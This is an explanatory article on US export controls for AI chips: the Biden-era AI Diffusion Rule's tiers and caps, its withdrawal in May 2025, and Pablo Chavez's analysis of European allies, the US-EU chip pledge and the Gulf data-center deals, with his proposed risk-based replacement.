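# Pablo Chavez on US AI Chip Export Controls and the AI Diffusion Rule

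## The AI Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal, January to May 2025

US export controls on AI chips determine which foreign buyers may receive the processors used to train and run advanced AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. At first they were aimed mainly at China. In January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, BIS extended them to the whole world with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule sorted countries into three groups and limited how much computing power most of them could buy. The Trump administration withdrew it four months later, two days before companies had to comply. Pablo Chavez, a technology policy analyst at two Washington research centers, objected to how the rule ranked American allies and later proposed a replacement.

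Chavez is an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and a non-resident fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He also writes a free newsletter, which Reletter's *Consensus Drift* entry describes as covering "the politics and political economy of the digital stack." He worked for the Senate Commerce Committee and as chief counsel to Senator John McCain, then spent most of his career in the technology industry, holding policy posts at Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft and leading global public policy for Google Cloud from 2018 to February 2022. CNAS (2022) announced his appointment that April. In its profile *Pablo Chavez*, CNAS discloses that he advises corporations on technology policy, with a focus on AI and cloud computing. CSET's profile, also titled *Pablo Chavez*, adds nonprofit organizations. Neither names the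 clients. Meridian's *Pablo Chavez* page lists him as founder and principal of Tech Policy Solutions Inc., and the consultancy Access Partnership's *Pablo Chavez* page lists him as a member of its advisory board. His work history is relevant to his arguments about access to foreign markets because Google and Microsoft rent out computing power from data centers around the world, a business that the Diffusion Rule would have limited.

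### The controls before 2025

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized chips running together for months. Nearly all of those chips are made using some American technology, so Washington can restrict AI development abroad by controlling chip exports. The background section of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes how these controls developed. In October 2022 the bureau (BIS) began to require a license for sending advanced chips, and the equipment for making them, to China, on the grounds that Chinese military and intelligence services would use the chips to design weapons, speed up battlefield decisions and run mass surveillance. A year later it revised the technical thresholds, added other countries of concern, and applied the license requirement to companies with a Chinese parent wherever they operated.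 In October 2024 it created a faster route for trusted data centers to obtain chips. In December 2024 it extended the controls to more manufacturing equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip.

All of these measures rested on the view that even a small number of advanced chips was dangerous in certain hands. The Diffusion Rule also addressed the risk that any buyer in a third country could collect so many chips that it could train a frontier model, or that some of them would leak to China.

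### How the rule worked

The BIS rule would have required exporters to get a license to ship an advanced chip to any buyer in any country, but exemptions and review policies softened this requirement depending on where the buyer was based. BIS measured chips by Total Processing Performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip counted as advanced if it reached 4,800 TPP, or 1,600 TPP with a high enough performance density.

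The rule placed the lightest restrictions on eighteen partners, which commentators call Tier 1: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway, Denmark, Finland, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS chose them because their governments had measures against diversion and their firms could be expected to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. A company based in one of them, with no parent company outside the list, could buy chips without a license after certifying that it would not transfer them to outsiders or rent them to outsiders for training the most advanced models.

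Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. BIS kept its existing policy of presumptively denying any license application. The presumption depended on where a company's parent was based, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany counted as Chinese.

Most of the world fell into Tier 2. A buyer there had three ways to get chips.

The easiest route was the low-volume exemption, which let a buyer receive up to 26,900,000 TPP of chips per calendar year without a license. The seller had to ship directly and notify BIS, and the buyer had to certify that its total purchases from all sellers stayed under the limit.

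Larger purchases needed a license and were subject to the country cap. BIS would approve applications by default until the chips it had licensed to that country reached 790,000,000 TPP, a single allocation for 2025 to 2027, and would deny them after that. Each application needed a purchase order for the actual quantity, and BIS promised to publish running totals, so in practice the allocation was first come, first served. A government that gave the US government satisfactory security assurances could have its country's cap raised by up to 100 percent.

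The third way was to become a Validated End User (VEU), a data center operator that BIS has approved in advance. The rule created two kinds. A *universal* VEU had to be based in the United States or one of the 18 partners, and a single approval let it build data centers anywhere outside Tier 3. It had to keep at least 75 percent of its total AI computing power in the United States and the partner countries, and could place no more than 7 percent in any other single country. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. A *national* VEU could come from any country outside Tier 3, but it needed a separate approval for each country where it wanted to build, and its TPP limit rose each quarter, from 633,000,000 at the start of 2025 to 5,064,000,000 in 2027.

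Both kinds of VEU had to meet the security standard that the US government sets for cloud services handling its most sensitive unclassified data. They also had to vet their staff for ties to Tier 3 governments, remove advanced Chinese chips and networking gear from their supply chains, and send BIS an inventory of their chips twice a year. The rule even banned windows in the server core. National VEUs also had to hand over customer lists and explain how they could prove that their chips had stayed in the country, for example by measuring how long signals took to reach secure servers nearby.

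The other half of the rule dealt with model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model permanently and can remove its safeguards more easily than someone who uses it through an online service. BIS therefore required a license to export the weights of any closed model (one whose weights are unpublished) trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more computational operations. It would apply a presumption of denial to applications for companies based outside the United States and its 18 partners. The license requirement also covered foreign developers who trained such models on chips subject to US controls. The rule did not control published weights. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, since a thief would have no reason to steal it, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved. Customers everywhere could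 still use the most advanced models over the internet.

### What the caps meant in chips

The TPP limits are easier to understand as numbers of chips. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI processor in the period before the rule, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second on dense matrices, the basis BIS uses for its count. Multiplying 989 by 16, the bit length, gives roughly 15,800 TPP per chip. The country cap is therefore equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, and the low-volume exemption to about 1,700.

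| Limit | TPP | H100 chips (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exemption, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 combined | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Country cap with full government assurances | 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 |
| National VEU, per company and country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| National VEU, per company and country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

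The odd-looking TPP numbers all convert to round numbers of H100s, which suggests that officials chose the amounts in H100s and then converted them to TPP. Newer chips are faster, so fewer of them would have used up the allowances.

Under the rule, a hypothetical Brazilian cloud company that wanted 20,000 H100s in early 2026 would need a license, because the order is far above the low-volume limit. If BIS granted the license, the order would use two fifths of the 50,000 H100s allocated to Brazil for all three years. A second company could get a license for the same amount, but a third would exceed the cap and be refused. If the first company became a national VEU instead, it could hold up to 120,000 H100s in Brazil in the first quarter of 2026, and none of them would count against the country's allocation.

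The country cap therefore applied only to a fairly narrow class of buyer, companies from Tier 2 countries that wanted more than 1,700 H100s a year and had no validated status. It did not limit the total computing power a country could host. National VEUs were exempt from it, as were companies based in the United States or the partner countries, whose license applications BIS would presume to approve. A universal VEU was limited only by its percentages, so an American company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in Brazil, more than all the unvalidated Brazilian buyers together. The count also excluded low-volume purchases and chips that passed through a country for manufacturing or storage, because BIS planned to add up only what it had licensed.

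The cap's effect on a Tier 2 company would have depended on how easily the company could get validated. The limits in the national VEU schedule are generous, but BIS made the status conditional on an arrangement between the company's government and Washington. BIS could revoke the status if either government ended that arrangement, so a company could lose its access even if it had met every requirement.

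### The official case for the rule

When the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, US intelligence agencies had judged that advanced AI models could help people without expertise develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and strengthen foreign militaries. The same models could speed up drug development and widen access to health care and education, and the administration accepted that the world would not get the full benefit unless trustworthy companies abroad could buy chips in large quantities. It also believed that American AI companies needed foreign data centers to keep their lead. Its stated strategy was to have the largest training clusters built where the risk of diversion was low, and to let the weights of the best American models leave the country only under strict security.

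To justify including countries that have no quarrel with the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security cited press and other public reports that Chinese companies had got around narrower license requirements by using subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips they could not buy at home. The bureau also set the national VEU limits about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it thought a frontier model would need, so that American officials could study each generation's risks before the means to build it spread.

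That last step required BIS to forecast in January 2025 how large a frontier training cluster would be in 2027. A training method that needed less compute would have made the forecast too high. BIS conceded part of this difficulty. It called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for what a model can do, said it would consider better measures, and planned to review the allocations every year. The argument about subsidiaries needs no such forecast and is stronger, although it supports a worldwide license requirement better than it supports any particular cap.

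### The withdrawal

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave companies until May 15 to comply, which left the next administration to decide whether to enforce it. On May 13 the new leadership announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says the requirements would have "stifled American innovation," burdened companies with new regulation, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status." Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, called the Biden policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries.

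The announcement contains no estimate of lost sales or compliance costs. In January BIS had expected the rule to generate only 800 additional filings, but that figure covered only paperwork, not the guards, audits and replacement equipment that validated data centers would have had to pay for. BIS also did not answer the argument about Chinese subsidiaries in third countries. It published three guidance documents alongside the withdrawal, which suggests that it still took the problem seriously. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists them. One warned companies that using China's own advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend line, could breach US export law. Another advised exporters on how to spot and prevent diversion. The third was a policy statement on the use of American chips to train Chinese AI models, which, as Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind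 Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains, relied on existing catch-all controls. Those controls depend on what a company knows about the end use of its product. BIS had replaced numerical limits that applied to everyone with a duty on each seller to notice when something was wrong. This duty is a lighter burden for honest companies, but it is harder to enforce against careless ones.

The withdrawal took an unusual legal form. On May 13, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), the Commerce Department "initiated" a rescission without yet repealing the rule: Kessler told staff not to enforce it, and BIS said it would later publish a Federal Register notice formalizing the repeal, with a replacement rule to follow. It gave no date for either. Until the formal repeal, the rule stayed in the regulations while exporters worked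 under the controls of 2022 to 2024. Those controls did not cover Brazil, so the imaginary company there could order its 20,000 H100s without a license.

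## European allies and the country tiers, January to September 2025

Nine days after Donald Trump took office, Chavez proposed a change to the AI Diffusion Rule's list of favored countries in *Trump Should Support European AI Allies* (2025), written with Matthew Eitel, chief of staff at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank. Tier 1, the group with nearly unrestricted access to American AI chips, included only ten of the EU's 27 members. The other 17, among them Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Czechia, Greece and Portugal, were in Tier 2, where the rule capped local companies' chip purchases. Of NATO's 32 members, 19 were in Tier 2.

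### The case for Poland and the Baltic states

In the full article in CEPA's online journal, Chavez and Eitel wrote that Trump could scrap the rule, as some American companies and members of Congress wanted, or use it to strengthen ties with particular allies. They did not ask him to keep it, but if he did, they wanted his team to announce at the coming Munich Security Conference that Poland and the three Baltic states had moved up to Tier 1.

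On security grounds, Chavez and Eitel argued that these are front-line states with a strong interest in keeping American technology out of hostile hands. They wrote that all four belong to the main export control systems and have committed to preventing diversion. Estonia leads NATO projects in cybersecurity and defense technology, and Poland invests heavily in AI for defense. Chavez and Eitel expected that, once in Tier 1, the four could spend more on AI for national security, as Trump wanted European allies to do. They also thought the four could help Washington in its disputes over EU regulation of American technology companies.

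They gave no figures for either benefit. The link to defense spending is weak, because a Polish defense agency could already have bought about 1,700 H100s a year without a license under the low-volume exemption.

On sales, the authors pointed out that Microsoft and Google had invested billions in Polish data centers and research and were expanding their support for AI in the Baltics. Chavez used to work for both companies. The rule would still have let both operate in Poland, since an American company with universal VEU status could place up to 7 percent of its computing power in any one Tier 2 country. Moving Poland to Tier 1 would have removed that limit. It would have made a bigger difference to Polish companies, which could then have bought chips without a cap, and to the American chipmakers selling to them. Some of those Polish buyers would have been cloud companies competing with Microsoft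 and Google, so American chipmakers probably had more to gain than American cloud providers.

### A tier line through the single market

EU law lets goods and services move freely between member states, and putting those states in different tiers would have made this harder. A German cloud company could have filled a data center in Frankfurt with AI chips without a license. It would have needed a license to install the same chips in Poznań, although BIS would have applied a presumption of approval. The company would also have had to certify that it would not rent the Frankfurt chips to a Polish startup for training the most advanced models. It would have lost its license exemption if a Polish group had bought it.

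Two members of the European Commission objected to the rule on the day BIS announced it. Their *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk." DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association representing more than 45,000 businesses, submitted a formal response to BIS on May 9, four days before the rule's withdrawal. It argued that the tier split discriminated between members of a single market with increasingly shared security interests. It also warned that the caps could hold computing clusters in Tier 2 countries below the size needed to train leading models.

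The European Commission wants to build "AI gigafactories," data centers with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If the chips were H100s, one in Poland would have used up the country's three-year allocation, even if BIS had doubled it. The project could have avoided the cap only if its operator had VEU status or came from a Tier 1 country.

DIGITALEUROPE asked Washington to treat the EU as one entity and put all of it in Tier 1. Chavez and Eitel's proposal would have left 13 members in Tier 2. A Czech company would have faced the same obstacles as before, and the Polish-Czech border would have become another boundary between the tiers. But their narrower request was easier for Washington to grant, because EU members enforce export controls through their own national authorities, and admitting the whole EU would have meant relying on even the weakest of those authorities.

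### The reasons for a small Tier 1

BIS did not cap Tier 1 companies, so it had to rely on their honesty and on their governments' ability to catch cheating. Each country it added to Tier 1 increased the risk of undetected cheating. BIS did not publicly explain why it left out each of the other countries. The Polish government asked and never got a clear answer, according to *Securing AI Chips in the Global Race to Build AI Hubs* (2026), an opinion article in Brussels Report.

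In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, Barath Harithas tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind the tiers. He inferred that loyalty was not enough, and that Washington wanted allies whose re-export controls and enforcement matched its own. By his account, officials saw some close partners in Eastern Europe as diversion risks. He offered no cases of chips being diverted through Poland or the Baltics, so his account explains how officials may have thought but does not show that they were right.

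Chavez and Eitel's argument has a gap. Most of their evidence (defense investment, NATO roles and good relations with Trump in his first term) is about loyalty, but a loyal government can still have too few inspectors to find out where 50,000 chips have gone. They partly met this objection by asking Washington to state any real security concerns in public and to agree with the four governments on standards for Tier 1 status. This proposal was better than the announcement in Munich because it would have let BIS check whether each country could enforce the rules.

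The two proposals also conflict. If countries enter Tier 1 by meeting published standards, Portugal or Czechia can qualify too, and a president cannot hand out places as favors. Chavez and Eitel wanted a policy that "privileges loyal allies," and they wrote that promoting the four would strengthen the rule. They asked for this only if Trump kept the rule, but they still accepted that Washington would rank its allies and objected only to where it placed four of them. They offered little to countries friendly to the United States but outside NATO's eastern front.

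### Whether Tier 2 countries would turn elsewhere

Harithas was more worried about those other countries. He thought several Tier 2 governments might choose a "Third Way" and build their own AI systems, which would be good enough for most uses and less dependent on Washington. The usual assumption was that a Tier 2 government would either try to get into Tier 1 or turn to China.

He expected this to happen slowly. At first, governments would use up their allocations and decide for themselves which national projects got the chips, and neighboring countries might pool theirs. Richer countries would then invest in specialized chips for particular industries, perhaps using RISC-V, an open standard for processor design that no company can withhold. They would also turn to open AI models, because the rule did not control published weights. China was becoming a leading supplier of these models.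 American control would last only while complying was less burdensome than switching, the alternatives remained inefficient, and Chinese technology improved more slowly than Washington expected.

His own evidence suggests that the danger was not imminent. He put Huawei's chips one to two generations behind Nvidia's and described most RISC-V work on AI as early-stage. The prediction was also not tested, because BIS withdrew the rule. Harithas had thought it more likely than not that Trump would keep and expand it.

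Harithas's argument still points to different priorities from Chavez and Eitel's. Countries that rely on American troops to deter Russia are among the least likely to abandon American technology. Harithas expected Malaysia and India to lose the most. Malaysia was projected to have 3.5 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2027, and India had about 3 gigawatts planned. For countries with large investments at risk, he proposed a "Tier 2A," with bigger allocations and faster approval if they agreed to enforce export controls more strictly. That was a better use of concessions than promoting Poland if the aim was to keep countries from leaving, though Chavez and Eitel's list was better for rewarding allies that had already sided with the United States.

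Europe had its own reasons to look for alternatives. Shortly before the rule came out, Eitel warned in another CEPA article that it would strengthen the European campaign for "digital sovereignty" and might revive talk of a European chip coalition. The campaign continued after the rule's withdrawal. More than a year later, McNeil (2026) reported in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, an Associated Press story, that European leaders still feared foreign suppliers could use the continent's dependence against it.

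### The $40 billion pledge

With the tiers gone, Brussels and Washington took up chips again in their trade talks. Trump and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, struck a deal in July 2025, and the two sides published its terms on August 21. In the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework on an agreement* (2025), the EU says it intends to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips for its data centers. It also "plans to work with" Washington on security requirements that match American ones, to stop technology from leaking to "destinations of concern," which the South China Morning Post took to mean China. In return, the United States "will endeavour to facilitate such exports" once the requirements are in place. The German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic policy institute, noted that the framework is not legally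 binding.

Chavez responded on September 2 with *What the U.S.-EU $40 Billion Chip Deal Means* (2025). The pledge did not specify who would buy the chips, how many, or by when, although the energy purchases in the same deal had a deadline of 2028.

In the full article for CEPA, he examined whether the EU had the money for its pledge. He found that the Commission wanted to raise more than $23 billion for up to five gigafactories but had awarded no contracts. The EU and its members were assembling a further $2 billion or so for smaller "AI Factories," which give startups and researchers access to supercomputers. The EU's program for buying supercomputers had up to $929 million through 2027. He put the total at about $26 billion, much of it for buildings and operations, and concluded that the pledge was unfunded. To spend $40 billion by 2028, the EU would have to enlarge its budgets or count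 purchases by member states outside the joint supercomputer program. He considered both difficult and thought the easiest option would be to extend the purchases past 2028.

The gap looks wider when measured in chips. Harithas priced 50,000 H100s at roughly $1.25 billion, or $25,000 each. At that price, $40 billion buys 1.6 million chips, while five gigafactories would hold 500,000. Newer chips cost more, but the EU would have to pay $80,000 per chip to spend $40 billion filling those five sites.

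The EU may meet the target by counting chips that private companies buy for themselves, a possibility Chavez did not discuss. Under the joint statement, the EU itself would procure $750 billion of American energy, but *All the trade promises the EU and the US never meant to keep*, by POLITICO's Gijs, Munster and colleagues (2026), describes that pledge as one about purchases by European businesses. If the chip pledge works the same way, the EU needs far less public money than Chavez assumed, and it has promised little beyond what its companies might have bought anyway.

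Chavez was just as doubtful about the security terms. The EU had to adopt the safeguards first, and Washington would then only try to help. It did not guarantee approval or supply, and supply depends on Nvidia and other manufacturers. Chavez expected American officials to use this discretion to approve particular operators and sites, perhaps with inspections, regular reports and a ban on moving chips elsewhere, as in the VEU program. He wrote that "Tier 1 unity in headlines" could therefore "function like Tier 2 treatment in practice." He judged the deal "net neutral" for now but saw a real risk that new conditions would slow European purchases. That same week, Trump had threatened to restrict exports of AI chips to Europe.

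None of those inspections or site approvals appear in the joint statement, so this part of his argument is a forecast. The statement's promise to "facilitate" exports gives it some support. After the withdrawal, sellers could already ship chips to nearly any European buyer without a license, so the promise means little unless Washington expects to have some way of holding exports up.

The comparison with Tier 2 is less exact. Chavez wrote that the old rule had put "EU countries" in Tier 2, though ten of them were in Tier 1. Those ten would lose the most under a system of site approvals, since their companies would have needed no license under the Diffusion Rule. The new system could be an improvement for the other 17, because it need not include a national cap and a data center in Poznań could qualify on the same terms as one in Frankfurt. Chavez did not oppose site approvals in themselves,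 and he proposed that Washington run such programs jointly with its allies.

### What became of the pledge

In November 2025, Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said the EU was negotiating contracts for chips worth over $40 billion, European Newsroom reported. The tariff part of the deal moved faster. EU governments gave it final approval on June 25, 2026, according to The Straits Times' *EU-US trade deal to take effect before Trump deadline* (2026). The European Commission now says it has "fully implemented its main commitments," meaning the tariff cuts. Gijs and colleagues reviewed the whole deal in July 2026 and found that many of its promises were proving hard to keep.

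Plans for the gigafactories have grown. McNeil reported that on July 30, 2026, the Commission offered €10 billion in funding for seven sites and said it hoped to attract another €20 billion from private investors. The total, about $34 billion, would fall short of the pledge even if all of it were spent on chips. TNW's *Japan says progress made on $550B pact* (2026) reports that only about €1 billion of Brussels' share is firmly committed, although the chips will come from American companies. TNW compares the EU's promise with Japan's trade deal, which created a $550 billion investment program and a process for choosing projects. By September 2026, Japan had committed $109 billion of that money, none of it to AI or chips. Chavez's judgment that the EU purchase was a headline without financing has held up so far.

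Cooperation on security has been uneven. SEMI Europe's *EU Policy Brief* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece had joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on technology supply chains. The Commission had pressed member states to join as a bloc, but several governments went ahead on their own, according to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*. By November, Trump's plan to upgrade the American-led AI alliance was meeting resistance in Europe, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). At the end of that month, the EU told Washington not to impose its China chip restrictions on Europe, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). That dispute concerns Europe's trade with China more than the security of its data centers.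 But the United States promised to help with chip exports only once European security requirements were "in line with" its own, and the dispute makes that harder.

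## The Gulf deals and Chavez's alternative to the tiers, May to October 2025

CSET published Chavez's paper *U.S. AI Statecraft* in October 2025, five months after the AI Diffusion Rule's withdrawal. Chavez supported the rule's aim of managing the spread of risky AI capabilities but criticized its design. He thought it sorted countries into "inflexible national categories" and left allies to guess whether politics, weak safeguards or the likely use of the chips had kept them out of the top category. He wanted access to depend on the actual risk and how far a partner had earned trust, as well as the partner's geopolitical value to the United States.

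By then American companies were supplying the Gulf through individual deals, and Chavez studied four of them. He supported the deals in principle because they could displace Chinese technology, open a large market to American companies and bring Gulf money into American AI. But he objected that each deal had either its own rules or no published rules.

### Who controls the Gulf data centers

The main Gulf partners are G42, an Emirati AI company whose majority shareholder is the UAE's national security adviser, and Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. The table shows what Chavez could establish from public sources.

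| Project | Owner of the site | Operator | Oversight beyond ordinary export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 (UAE, 2024) | G42 | Microsoft runs the cloud, G42 the buildings | Binding agreement between the companies |
| Stargate UAE (2025) | G42 | G42 runs the buildings; OpenAI, Oracle and others expected to run the AI systems | US-UAE partnership, security terms unsettled |
| Amazon Web Services–Humain (Saudi Arabia, 2025) | Undisclosed | Amazon runs the cloud, Humain its own language models | None disclosed |
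| Nvidia–Humain (Saudi Arabia, 2025) | Humain | Humain | None disclosed |

Microsoft's deal has the most detailed safeguards. The company invested $1.5 billion in G42, took a board seat and signed an agreement that both governments helped to negotiate. A joint committee is meant to check compliance every quarter, G42 has to screen out Chinese customers, and disputes go to arbitration in London rather than to the UAE's courts. But neither company has released the text. The agreement appears to cover only the systems that Microsoft operates, and G42 also builds data centers without Microsoft.

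Humain's deal with Nvidia gives it the most independence. If Microsoft discovers a Chinese military customer on its servers in Abu Dhabi, it can close the account. Nvidia can't do that at a Saudi data center, because it sells the machines and Humain runs them. Chavez concluded that the further American companies are from a system's daily operation, the harder it is to notice and fix problems. That is a sound reason to prefer sites with an American operator, although that preference also favors cloud companies such as his former employers.

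### 500,000 chips a year

A preliminary agreement reported in May 2025 would let the UAE import up to 500,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips a year. G42 would get 100,000, and American companies building in the UAE would get the other 400,000. The Diffusion Rule capped the UAE, a Tier 2 country, at about 50,000 H100s, Nvidia's previous generation, for all of 2025 to 2027. The deal appears to allow ten times as many chips in one year as the rule allowed in three.

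The comparison is inexact because the cap did not apply to American companies. Only G42's share, 300,000 chips over three years, should be compared with it. A Blackwell chip has at least twice the TPP of an H100, so G42's share equals at least 600,000 H100s, or twelve times the cap. Even as a national VEU, G42 would have been limited to about 320,000 H100s in 2027. If the chips arrived, the deal would be much more generous than either of the rule's limits. The agreement's length was uncertain, and it was not a license.

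### Licenses up to November 2026

The Gulf states still needed licenses for advanced chips after Washington withdrew the Diffusion Rule, because it had imposed controls on the region in 2023 over fears that chips would be diverted to China. Microsoft was the first company to get new licenses for the UAE under Trump. In September 2025 the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of 60,400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip with about a third of the H100's TPP, on top of the 21,500 that Microsoft already had there. The total equals about 26,000 H100s.

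G42 and Humain waited for approval until November 19, 2025, when the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorized each company to buy up to 35,000 GB300s, a Blackwell model, if it met security and reporting requirements. That was about a third of G42's annual share under the May agreement. Earlier the same day, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, according to Hancock's *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (2026).

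The US government eased chip exports to the UAE much further in July 2026. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a BIS rule published in the Federal Register, lets the Emirati government, G42 and its subsidiary Core42 receive advanced chips without a license. Eight American companies may do the same in the UAE: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The rule sets no limit on quantity. G42 and Core42 will lose their approval on April 6, 2027, unless BIS extends it, and they will have to apply again if they have not become American companies by then. Every other company in the UAE still needs a license or its own approval.

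Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) notes that Saudi Arabia did not get this status. In October 2026, Humain and Nvidia announced a further 84 megawatts of capacity with around 27,000 chips. Of this, 50 megawatts is for an American customer that The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) does not name.

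### Drift, leakage and Gulf money

Chavez uses "drift" to describe how a licensed data center gradually moves beyond effective American oversight. In his example, a Gulf operator starts with 100,000 licensed chips. To meet demand, it adds a few thousand more, then extra power and cooling, then another building. Each change is small and seems to comply with the rules. After several rounds, the site is far larger than the one American officials approved, but nothing has made them review it as a whole.

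Humain's plans leave plenty of room for this. Chavez cites an estimate that a rack of 72 GB300s draws about 140 kilowatts. At that rate, the first 18,000 chips in Humain's Nvidia deal need about 35 megawatts. The planned campus would have 500 megawatts, enough for more than ten times as many chips.

Where every shipment needs a license, though, drift can happen only if BIS judges each application separately and never adds them up. The Diffusion Rule, which Chavez found inflexible, already addressed drift by tracking totals through its ceilings and inventories for national VEUs. He wants officials to reassess a site's cumulative growth but does not say how much growth should trigger a reassessment. G42 no longer needs a license for each shipment, so for now it can expand in the way he described.

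Leakage is a more familiar risk. A partner might pass chips to a Chinese company, fail to protect model weights, or rent computing power to an intermediary that hides the real user. G42 has removed Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies, but Chavez notes continuing reports of possible diversion through the UAE. He thinks safeguards can reduce leakage but not end it, and that Washington should accept some because giving the market to China would be worse. He does not test that judgment by estimating how many chips might leak or how many China could supply in America's place. He adds that a partner could keep all its chips at home and still use them in ways Washington dislikes, such as training national models under its own rules on data and surveillance.

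The third danger is that American companies, and then American policy, come to depend on Gulf money. Chavez suggests that a chipmaker might serve Gulf buyers before US government agencies, or that a company might keep quiet about human rights to protect its funding. Foreign capital could also influence export decisions. He gave no example of this in October 2025, but the July 2026 rule raises the question, because in it BIS promises to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. MGX had used a digital currency issued by a Trump family-affiliated company for a $2 billion investment, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), and Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify. The timing does not prove that money influenced the decision. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026)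 attributes the change to the military partnership and the UAE's promises to prevent diversion, though it also mentions Emirati commitments to invest in American data centers.

Chavez made a related criticism of sales to China. In August 2025 Trump said he would license Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 chips for export there if the companies paid the US government 15 percent of the revenue. Chavez called this a "pay-to-export" model that could weaken American leverage and make transfers of advanced technology seem normal without much oversight. He made the point in an endnote and did not develop it, but it is a strong one, because a payment does not stop a chip from being misused and gives the government a financial reason to approve the next sale. In November 2026 Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026) reported new approvals.

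### What Chavez would put in place of the tiers

Chavez wants officials to judge access by four criteria. Strategic alignment means the partner shares American interests and the relationship is likely to last. Intended use separates civilian and commercial work from military uses or mass surveillance. Institutional capacity is the partner's ability to enforce safeguards. Deployment scale covers a site's power supply, computing density and complexity, because ordinary compliance checks may be inadequate for very large sites.

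A close ally with reliable institutions would get advanced chips by default if it met basic conditions such as excluding Chinese hardware, preventing diversion and attesting to civilian use. A country with weaker institutions or looser ties to Washington would get narrower access. American companies might need direct contractual control of the system there, with monitoring while it runs and limits on the most advanced capabilities. If these measures could not contain the main risks, Washington would deny access.

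Three layers of agreements would put this into practice:

- Governments would agree on where data centers may go, how much computing power they may hold and what security they need. Chavez wants a standard text with some national provisions, to avoid starting from scratch with each country.
- VEU status would supply common rules on audits, inspections and reporting. It is voluntary at present. Chavez suggests requiring it for large projects and for partners with weak oversight, while making the program simpler.
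- Contracts between companies, like Microsoft's with G42, would turn these duties into daily procedures, such as controls on who can use the system.

The mix of contracts, government agreements and VEU terms would depend on who runs the site. If an American company runs it, Washington can rely more on the company's contract. If the host country does, Washington needs a firmer government agreement and stricter VEU terms.

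For trusted allies, Chavez proposes jointly run VEU programs, perhaps beginning with pilots. The ally would help write the security standards and share enforcement, which could also ease European resentment of American gatekeeping. He wants BIS to hire more licensing, enforcement and technical staff, and the State Department to post AI specialists to important embassies. He also proposes an AI Cooperation Forum, which would coordinate public and private investment and share security practices to help trusted countries develop their own AI under agreed safeguards. He does not name its members or say who would pay for it.

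### Poland and Saudi Arabia under the new criteria

Poland can illustrate how Chavez's criteria might work, though he does not apply them to a particular country himself. Given Poland's alliance ties and export controls, a Polish cloud company serving hospitals and businesses should get chips by default. An AI gigafactory, however, could need VEU status because of its size alone, even though Poland's loyalty is not in doubt. The Polish government could help run the inspections under a joint program, and no national cap would apply. Poland would fare better than in Tier 2, though its largest sites would fare worse than in Tier 1.

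Under Chavez's approach, Humain's deal with Nvidia would face stricter terms because Saudi Arabia is a partner but not a treaty ally, the planned national models are partly for government use, and no American company would run the machines. The deal would need a government agreement and VEU status before large deliveries, rules on surveillance, and a new review as the site grew. An Amazon-run site in the same country could rely more on Amazon's own controls. This approach improves on the tiers, which sorted buyers mainly by where their parent company was based and gave less weight to who would operate the chips.

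### Discretion, speed and an unused program

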